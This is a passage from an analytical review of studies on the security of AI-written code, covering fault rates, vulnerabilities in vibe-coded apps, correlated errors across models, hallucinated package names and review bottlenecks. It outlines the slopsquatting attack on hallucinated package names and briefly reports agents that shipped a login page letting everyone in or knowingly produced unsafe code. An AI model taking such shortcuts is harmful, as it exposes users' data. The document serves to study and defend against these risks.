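| All | 2,000 | 250 (12.5%) | 450 | 30 (6.7%) |

If 9% of human-written functions are faulty, the AI-written code that people published is worse, at 12.5%, and what the model originally produced is worse still, at 20%. A researcher who relies on labels will nevertheless conclude that AI-written code is safer than human-written code, because they will measure its fault rate as 6.7%.

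The bias could run the other way, because some people label AI-written code when they don't trust it and want to warn the next reader. Mao and colleagues could not tell which motive was more common. They describe their results as the combined effect of the models and the people who chose and edited the code.

Missing labels make the estimate for published AI code wrong, because a study misses the faults in code that careless programmers leave unlabelled, even though those faults still reach users. Repairs don't make the estimate wrong. When careful programmers fix faults before publishing, fewer faults reach users, and a study of published code should count that. But a low fault rate in code that programmers have read carefully doesn't show that they can stop reading it.

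### Pull requests before anyone merges them

CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 470 pull requests from open-source projects. Those written with AI averaged 10.83 issues each, against 6.45 for the others, or 1.7 times as many.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because people may still repair or reject a pull request. To bring both groups down to about 4.3 issues per pull request, reviewers would have to remove 60% of the issues from AI-written pull requests and 33% from human-written ones. Published AI-written code would then have no more issues than human code, but reviewers would have removed three times as many from each pull request. That would support the authorship claim, because AI-written code would need more checking to reach the same quality.

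The gap could also come from the different units. CodeRabbit counts issues per pull request, while Mao and colleagues count alerts per thousand lines. If the AI-written pull requests were 68% longer on average, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. Counting per pull request is the better measure only if people and agents were doing tasks of the same size, and they may not have been.

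Like Veracode, CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result. Its comparison is less useful than a matched one within the same projects, but it covers a stage that Mao and colleagues could not observe.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives some idea of what reviewers face at that stage. It reports 853 Semgrep warnings in 675 security-related pull requests from AI agents, including ones that projects had rejected or not yet decided on. The most common type concerned search patterns that can take a very long time to process text supplied by an attacker. Others were for building database commands by joining pieces of text, as in the flawed balance page. A study of merged code can't show how many flaws agents propose, because it leaves out rejected pull requests.

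### Guessing the author from style

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that recognises AI-written code by its style, so it can find such code even when nobody has labelled it. They ran it on changes to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

The reported severity was about the same for AI-written and human-written vulnerabilities, with medians of 7.0 and 7.1 on the standard ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-written vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-written ones. If these figures were reliable, AI-written vulnerabilities would be slightly more exposed and about as serious, which would raise *c*.

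But the detector is too inaccurate to support them. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, it classified 71.8% of files correctly. Its published precision and recall imply that it mislabeled about 29% of the human files as AI-written, so it would flag about that share of files even in a collection with no AI-written code.

Several of the main results are near or below that level. The detector classified 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, and it attributed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI. False alarms alone could produce all of these results. If both groups of vulnerabilities consist mainly of human code, that would explain why they are equally severe.

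The dates give another reason to doubt the estimates. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Their examples of human code date from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may be reacting to modern programming habits as well as to AI. TypeScript, the language with the highest reported AI share (45%), first appeared in 2012, after those examples were written.

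The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI makes software safer overall. One part reports that AI accounts for a larger share of new vulnerabilities than of fixes in every language examined, while another reports that its share of fixes stayed three to five percentage points above its share of new vulnerabilities throughout 2022. The study deserves credit for trying to measure unlabelled code, but it provides no usable estimate of relative risk.

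### Applications built almost entirely by AI

Authorship is much clearer when AI wrote nearly everything. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or Lovable, a service that builds apps from a description. They included only applications whose first commit came from AI, along with at least 90% of all commits and lines.

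The researchers randomly picked 200 web applications from the 984 that were live on the internet. Two AI agents audited each one twice, with different sets of security instructions. Another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit the suspected flaws, partly by sending harmless requests to the live sites, and two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining reports. The audits produced 11,150 initial reports, many of them duplicates, and both researchers judged 1,186 vulnerabilities exploitable. These are much better evidence than static-analysis warnings.

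Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The most common problem, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, where a program lets people see or do things they shouldn't. One belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from missing security measures that the user probably never mentioned, such as permission checks on the server. Others began as shortcuts. In one application, the agent wrote a login page before the database had anywhere to store passwords, so it let everybody in and left a note to add the password check later. Nobody added the check before the site went live.

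These figures describe a serious problem, but they include no comparison group of human-written code. The paper also cites OWASP figures in which broken access control affects 3.74% of applications, about a seventeenth of the 64% rate for vibe-coded ones. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, because the surveys covered different software and looked for flaws in different ways. Four AI audits followed by human inspection will find far more flaws than a routine scan.

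Application size would also complicate any such comparison. The smallest applications had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines and the largest had 0.22, with an average of 0.41. Comparing small AI-written apps with large commercial products could therefore show a nearly fourfold difference unrelated to AI.

The right human group for comparison isn't obvious. Half of the 9,041 applications took less than nine days from first commit to last. An experienced team building the same thing in nine months would probably do better, while a beginner building it by hand in nine days might do worse. Many of the users couldn't have built their applications at all without AI, so in those cases AI increased the amount of insecure software by raising *V*, whatever its effect on *d*.

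Deng and colleagues also can't tell whether anybody read the code. A user might have inspected every line and asked the agent to make each correction, and the application would still count as at least 90% AI-written. Most of the applications were probably built too quickly for that, so the results probably mix the effects of AI authorship and lack of review.

To see what makes a difference, the researchers recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had arisen and gave an agent the same tasks again. They did 210 runs in each setting. The standard setting used a short request and GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model.

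| Change from the standard setting | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |

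The detailed requests probably did harm because the agent followed them literally and relied less on its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability returned, the agent had noticed the risk but produced the unsafe code anyway, often with a warning.

Each run was checked only for the same or a similar flaw, so it could pass even if the code contained a different one. Even so, the same model was four times as likely to repeat a vulnerability with one kind of request as with another. AI-written code has no single defect density on which to base a rule. A project's maintainers would learn more from seeing how someone asked for a change than from knowing only that AI wrote it.

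### How long the flaws last

A flaw does more damage the longer it stays in the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked flaws over time in 302,600 commits tagged as the work of five AI assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin). The commits came from 6,299 public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysers on the changed files as they were just before and after it. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether it was still in the latest version of the project.

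About 9% of the commits added at least one warning, for a total of 484,366 warnings. Most (89.3%) were for code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% were for likely errors and 4.7% for security weaknesses. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 86% of the warnings were real.

At the end of the study, 22.7% of the trackable warnings remained. The share was 21.3% for warnings less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond nine months. If programmers were steadily fixing old warnings, the oldest group should have had the lowest share remaining. Programmers may instead tend to deal with a problem early or leave it alone, though the groups date from different periods and may differ in other ways. Some warnings disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole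 file.

In one case, Copilot added a database command to Microsoft's data-formulator project and inserted a table name from the user directly into the command. This is the same mistake as on the flawed balance page, and it stayed in the code for several weeks. In another case, Devin used a variable it had never defined, which crashed a function in the popular tool Firecrawl. The repair took 42 days.

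AI assistants also remove old problems. Their commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about one and a half times as many security warnings as they removed. A growing project usually gains warnings whoever writes the new code, so this ratio needs to be compared with the ratio for human commits before it can support a claim about authorship.

Liu and colleagues did not include a comparison with human-written code because commits without an AI tag may still contain AI-written code. That was reasonable, but it means nobody can say whether 22.7% is high. Their paper cites earlier research in which smells in human-written code also lasted a long time. The finding does show that checking should continue after code is merged, which is equally true of human-written code.

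### Tracing a public vulnerability to an AI tool

All of these studies start from code and look for flaws. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead starts from publicly reported vulnerabilities and traces them back to the tool that may have caused them. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told the university that it should help show which tools and ways of working create the most risk.

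Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes how a team traces vulnerabilities to AI-written code. The team collects advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, from CVE records and several other databases, then looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. The fix shows which lines were at fault, and the project's history shows which earlier commit introduced them. If that earlier commit carries the signature of one of about 50 AI tools, the team flags it. AI agents then study the project's history to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the vulnerability.

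Georgia Tech SSLab's public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 such vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical in severity. One is a flaw in the program MyTube that let somebody without an account gain an administrator's powers.

The monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. This doesn't show that Claude Code is the most dangerous tool, because many people use it and Zhao says that it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

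Zhao calls the total a lower bound. OpenClaw, an AI assistant built largely with AI, has more than 300 advisories, but its developers removed most of the signatures, so the team can confirm only about 20 as AI-linked. Zhao estimates from such projects that the true number is five to ten times higher, or about 400 to 700. Many vulnerabilities also never get a public identifier.

The opposite mistake is to treat the count as a proportion. By March the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, or under 0.2%. At the time, Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that AI-written code is many times safer than human code, which Zhao told The Register was not credible. An advisory with no AI signature may still involve AI-written code. The method also needs a known fix to start from, and only 24% of the advisories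 on the dashboard have one.

### What a rising count leaves out

A researcher comparing the risks of AI-written and human-written code needs to know how much of each there is and how many vulnerabilities came from each.

**relative risk = (AI vulnerabilities / AI code) / (human vulnerabilities / human code)**

The Radar provides a minimum for the first of these and little information about the others. A rough calculation shows how much the missing information matters. About 11,200 of the 46,831 advisories have a known fix. Suppose that all the AI-linked vulnerabilities are among those 11,200 and that people caused the rest. The table gives the relative risk for different guesses about the number of AI-linked vulnerabilities and AI's share of the code where vulnerabilities could have arisen. A value of 1 means that AI-written and human-written code are equally risky.

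| AI-linked vulnerabilities | AI wrote 2% of the code | AI wrote 4% | AI wrote 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (confirmed) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 400 (Zhao's lower estimate) | 1.8 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 700 (Zhao's upper estimate) | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.76 |

On these guesses, AI-written code could be anywhere from twelve times safer than human code to three times as dangerous. AI's share of code is hard to estimate for this comparison. Claude Code's 4% leaves out every other tool, which suggests a higher figure. But many vulnerabilities reported in early 2026 were in code that people had written years before, when AI's share was close to zero, which suggests a lower one.

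The rise from six to 35 in two months has the same weakness. If the amount of AI-written code in use also grew sixfold, the risk per line stayed the same. Growth on that scale does happen. Agents opened about six times as many pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 as in March.

The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that disclosures of all vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. They connect the surge with AI systems that find flaws faster than people can repair them. Better bug-hunting raises the number of known vulnerabilities in both old human code and new AI-written code, so a project that counts only the AI-linked ones would record a steep rise even if new code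 had not become worse.

For the volume claim the count needs no such correction, since somebody has to repair every vulnerability whatever the rate per line.

### The studies compared

Only two of the main studies have a human comparison group that is at all credible, and they disagree.

| Study | What it compared | AI tools | Direction of the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Labelled AI code and earlier human code in the same projects | 11 tools, mostly general chatbots, to the end of 2025 | Fewer alerts in AI code, equal high-risk alerts, more later changes | Careful people may be the ones who label |
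| CodeRabbit | 470 pull requests, with and without AI | Various | 1.7 times as many issues with AI | Counts per pull request; the company sells AI review |
| Wang and colleagues | Code that a detector classed as AI or human | Unknown, 2022 to 2025 | Similar severity; contradictory on the overall effect | Detector misjudges about 29% of human files |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications, with no human group | Claude Code and Lovable | 91% had a vulnerability | Can't separate AI authorship from lack of review |
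| Liu and colleagues | Warnings in tagged AI commits over time, with no human group | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, to early 2026 | 22.7% of warnings survived | No way to tell whether that is high |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | Public vulnerabilities traced to AI tools | About 50 tools, to March 2026 | 78 confirmed and rising | Misses unsigned code and has no denominator |

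## Whether AI mistakes repeat across many programs

Two collections of programs can have the same defect density but very different risks, because the programs in one may all share a single mistake rather than each having its own.

Take 1,000 programs again, this time each with a 1% chance of containing a particular flaw. On average, ten will have it, whether programmers make mistakes independently or one model wrote everything and makes this mistake either every time or never. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from its average, is much larger with the single model. With independent mistakes it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. With the single model, which has a 1% chance of putting the flaw in all 1,000 programs, it is about 100.

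Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of programs, *p* the chance that each has the flaw, and *ρ* the correlation between any two programs (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always have the flaw together). The standard deviation is then the square root of:

**n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

| Correlation between programs | Average number with the flaw | Standard deviation |
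|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in any two programs, but across 1,000 it more than triples the standard deviation.

The average harm can differ too, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose an attack on this flaw costs $50,000 to develop and brings in $1,000 from each vulnerable program. A criminal who wants a profit would leave ten vulnerable programs alone, since they would bring in only $10,000, but a thousand would bring in $1 million. Repairs also take longer if the same few specialists have to help everyone. A firm that can clean up 50 programs a week would finish ten in a day or two but need 20 weeks for 1,000.

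### Models that fail on the same questions and tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

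Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people also fall for tempting wrong options. These figures therefore don't show that models share more errors than people do, but they suggest that consulting several models gives less protection than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

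In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested whether AI-written programs fail the same tests more often than chance predicts. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, discarded the programs that failed three basic tests, and ran the rest on a larger set. For each pair of programs, they calculated how many failures the two would share by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they should share one failure on average (4 × 5 / 20). About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicted. On extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, 72% of pairs did.

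When groups of five programs voted on each answer, the share of problems solved perfectly rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped somewhat, but rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, but two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Some tests are also harder than others, so human programmers would probably have shared some of these failures too.

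The evidence on security flaws is thinner but similar. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares small automation scripts, such as email senders and web scrapers, that three models wrote from identical requests. Only three of the resulting vulnerabilities were unique to one model. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents produced up to 50% fewer vulnerabilities, but that different models, including the AI reviewers on those teams, shared many of the remaining blind spots.

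Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether knowing which model wrote an application helps predict its flaws. For each of six models, they recorded which static-analysis warnings tended to accompany common features, such as logging in or uploading a file. They then used these records to predict warnings in kinds of application they had left out of the records. In the best case, at least one predicted warning was correct for 86% of these applications, though this is easier to achieve when each prediction names several warnings. The researchers tested only AI-written applications, so their results don't show whether a list of common human mistakes would work just as well on human-written ones.

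### Shared style and shared decisions

Improta and colleagues found that AI-written code was more templated than human code, but code can look alike without having the same faults. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined coding style and problem-solving methods separately in 61,565 submissions to contests on Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive program from the same data. After ChatGPT appeared, the submissions grew more alike in details such as variable names and the commands for loading data. Burtch found no such convergence in the methods contestants used to solve the problem.

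Programs that use randomness often start from a fixed "seed" so that other people can reproduce the results. Any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42% of the submissions that set a seed used it in late 2022, and 92% did in May 2026.

Burtch says the details converge because people choose the method themselves and leave the details to the model. This helps preserve variety in problem-solving but not in security, because people often leave security to the model as well. Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the vulnerabilities in their vibe-coded applications to protections that the user had probably never mentioned. If Burtch is right, decisions about these protections are the most likely to be the same in thousands of programs. Kaggle also gives contestants a reason to do something different, which a company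 that only wants a working login page doesn't have.

### Packages that do not exist

Invented packages are the clearest example of a repeated AI mistake that attackers can use. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing it themselves. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from one called npm. Anyone can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

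Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But in an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can put many programming questions to a model, collect the package names it invents, and register a malicious package under one of them. If the model later recommends the same name to a programmer who installs it, the attacker's code runs on that programmer's machine.

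Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. The code named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. Only 13% of the invented Python names differed from a real name by one or two characters.

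The attack works only if a model invents the same name repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by running the same prompts again. Names were repeated less between models, and 81% of them never came from more than one model.

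In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The rate for the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, was also 3.6%, so the lowest rate had not improved in two years, although the open model in the group had caught up with the commercial ones. Stronger models have since replaced these five. Weaker models still name nonexistent packages much more often, and *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including small open ones. Looking up relevant real packages before the model answered cut that rate to 11.5%.

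All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of the invented recommendations (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered them could reach users of all five models, although the registries would refuse some of the names. Four npm names, for example, belong to a namespace that only one organisation can use.

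Attackers have made little use of this so far. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect the names. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had already removed.

People get package names wrong too, and attackers were registering common misspellings long before language models wrote code. Just over half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package by a single character, so people might well make some of the same mistakes. Neither study measured how often programmers get package names wrong without AI.

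### Twenty-seven human versions and 48 AI versions

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each output by majority vote. The method depends on the teams rarely making the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Every version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

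Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independent failures would have produced. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. The common faults involved students from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

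In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models in total, and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests.

| | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
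| Average failures per version, in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The human versions had ten times as many joint failures as expected if versions failed independently, and the AI versions had less than four times as many. The AI versions look more independent on this measure partly because one unusually bad Python version failed 10,469 tests, nearly always alone, and accounts for about three-quarters of their expected joint failures. Among the 17 Rust versions, about five joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

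In each experiment, 21 versions failed at least once. The 21 human versions all had different numbers of failures, so no two can have failed on exactly the same tests. Of the 21 AI versions, 16 seem to have failed on exactly the same tests, judging by the number of matching pairs that Ron and colleagues report. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many AI versions instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in code from several companies' models.

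In this experiment, the AI versions failed less often than the human ones, but their failures were much more alike. The comparison is limited because it covers one small program and students wrote the human versions in the 1980s. The models may also have seen published solutions, and some of them were closely related.

Voting still helped the AI versions. Groups of three averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single versions, because two good versions can outvote a bad one. Voting couldn't help when at least two of the three had the geometry mistake, and those groups failed 419 tests.

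### Finding and repairing a shared flaw

Human-written software can spread flaws in the same way. A mistake in a shared library reaches every program that uses it, as Heartbleed did through OpenSSL. Burtch also cites recent disruptions involving Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, which many organisations depended on. AI may extend this risk to code that teams used to write separately, such as login pages. Anyone who tampered with a popular model or its training data would also gain a way into many programs at once.

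A shared flaw helps defenders in one way, because somebody only has to discover it once. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao warns that attackers who find such a flaw in one AI-written project can scan thousands of others for it. Defenders can run the same scan. If all 1,000 programs in the first example had the flaw and each had a reviewer with a 65% chance of noticing it, about 350 programs would still ship with it. But at least one reviewer would almost certainly notice it and could warn everyone else.

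The outcome then depends on how many owners act on the warning. Suppose somebody writes a static analyser rule that detects the flaw 90% of the time, and 80% of owners run it and fix what it finds. That leaves 280 of the 1,000 programs flawed. Since the chance of the shared flaw occurring was only 1%, the average is 2.8 flawed programs. If the flaw had instead occurred independently in ten programs, perhaps nobody would have written a rule, and all ten would have stayed vulnerable. Sharing a flaw can therefore lower the average number of flawed programs while leaving a small chance that one attack works on 280.

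Mistakes in a library are easier to repair than mistakes in model-written code, because the library's maintainers can publish one corrected version for everybody to install. Model-written code can't be corrected centrally in this way, since each copy may differ slightly and there is no list of the programs that contain it. Invented packages are an exception, because registries can block their names. If PyPI prohibits a name, or npm puts a harmless placeholder there, this protects users of every model from that name. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list of shared names to PyPI's security team for this reason.

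Developers can also correct the model so that it stops making the mistake in new code. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages, and the share of packages it invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt also fell, from 51% to 25%. A second model's score fell only from 20% to 16%, but it still invented 10% of its packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the model's output as it writes. Checking only that each package exists would not be enough because, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes, an invented name passes that check once an attacker has registered it.

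Correcting one company's model does not correct the others. Churilov suggests that different models invent the same names because they learned from the same public tutorials and documentation, which often use informal names for packages. Even if every company corrected its model, the programs that people have already built with older models would not change, and their owners may not know which model wrote them.

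## Whether checking can keep pace with output

Suppose each of a team's 25 developers spends two hours a day reviewing colleagues' work, for a total of 50 hours. If the team produces 50 changes a day, each change can get an hour of review. Coding agents then raise output to 120 changes a day, but the team stays the same size. The reviewers can cut the time for each change to 25 minutes, or they can keep spending an hour on each and let the backlog grow by 70 changes a day. After four working weeks, 1,400 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait 28 working days for its turn.

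The team could also merge the other 70 without reading them. Or everyone could review for almost five hours a day, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

To compare these choices, suppose one change in ten contains a defect, and a reviewer who spends an hour on a change has a 65% chance of finding it, the rate at which Braz and colleagues' participants noticed the SQL injection. Suppose also that the reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining defects in each minute of reading. The share of defects missed after *t* minutes is then 0.35^(t/60), which is 35% after an hour and 65% after 25 minutes.

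| What the team does | Changes merged per day | Defects that escape per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents: 50 changes, an hour each | 50 | 1.75 |
| 120 changes, 25 minutes each | 120 | 7.7 |
| 120 changes, an hour each for 50, the rest unread | 120 | 8.75 |
| 120 changes, an hour each for 50, the rest wait | 50 | 1.75 |

If the reviewers hurry, output rises by a factor of 2.4 but escaped defects rise by a factor of 4.4, even though the code is no worse. The escape rate *e* therefore depends on the number of lines *V* when review time is fixed. To keep escapes at 1.75 a day, defects per change would have to fall by 77%. The result is the same whether the extra changes come from agents or from newly hired programmers who do no reviewing.

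Reviewing all 120 changes quickly does less harm than leaving 70 unread only because this example treats every change alike. Suppose a defect in any of 50 changes does ten times as much harm as a defect in any of the other 70. Reviewing those 50 for an hour each and merging the rest unread then causes 24.5 units of harm a day, compared with 36.8 if every change gets 25 minutes of review.

### Longer queues and larger changes

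Company records suggest that many teams have let work pile up. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers two years of data from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering work, collected the data automatically from its customers' systems. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
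|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |

Time in review includes hours when nobody is looking at the change, so the fivefold rise doesn't mean people read five times as carefully. Faros thinks reviewers are struggling with code that wasn't ready for review, but a growing queue would produce the same figure.

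The two incident figures are inconsistent. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their old level and monthly incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but developers merged 16% more of them. The figures may come from different groups of companies, because Faros included any measure for which at least six companies had data. The claim that incidents per change have tripled is too unreliable to use as an estimate.

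The bug figures are more consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 29%, which implies about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the 16% that Faros recorded. But pull requests also got 51% larger, so bugs per changed line seem to have fallen by about 15% (1.287 / 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Faros describes the code as declining in quality, but says it hasn't yet examined how much of the rise in bugs comes from larger pull requests. On this rough calculation, its customers have the same problem as the hypothetical firm whose code got better per line while its total defects grew.

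These figures are correlations. Teams change over two years for reasons besides AI, and Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same.

Surveys by DORA, a research programme at Google, suggest a similar but smaller effect. DORA's measures of instability include the share of software releases that fail and the share that are unplanned fixes. *DORA 2025* (2025), an account of the annual report by the analyst firm RedMonk, quotes the report's estimate that people who use AI more report more instability than otherwise similar people who use it less. The heavier users also report higher output and better code. In 2024, AI use was also associated with more instability, but with lower output rather than higher.

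The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites DORA's report on the returns from AI, in which the modelled share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. At those rates, the team with 50 hours of review would have 7.2 failed changes a day instead of 2.5, mostly because there are more changes. The post also reports a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, but this is so close to Faros's figure that it probably isn't independent evidence.

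Developers describe the extra checking as a drawback of using AI. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report on 1,110 written comments from Google engineers in late 2025. The comments covered ten uses of AI, from writing code to learning, and engineers complained about verifying the results in all ten. One said that reviewing another person's code was much harder than writing it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey in which teams using AI said that the volume of changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to judge. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

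### How much code nobody reads

Faros found more merges without review, but public projects on GitHub seem to have moved the other way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests written by agents. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-written pull requests. Maintainers may have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then learned to review it about as often as human-written code.

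Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. The developer's reading matters because it restores the author's own check, but in these cases no second person has examined the code.

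*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from busy open-source projects in AI research. Changes with traceable AI use had a lower review rate than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight. Among the people who submitted the most changes, the review rate fell below 30% whether or not they used AI, so the volume of submissions may partly explain why some code goes unread.

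Projects therefore seem to skip review for people who submit a lot of code, and many of those people use AI. This supports the claim about volume better than the claim about authorship. But AI also lets one person submit that much, and in these projects code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026.

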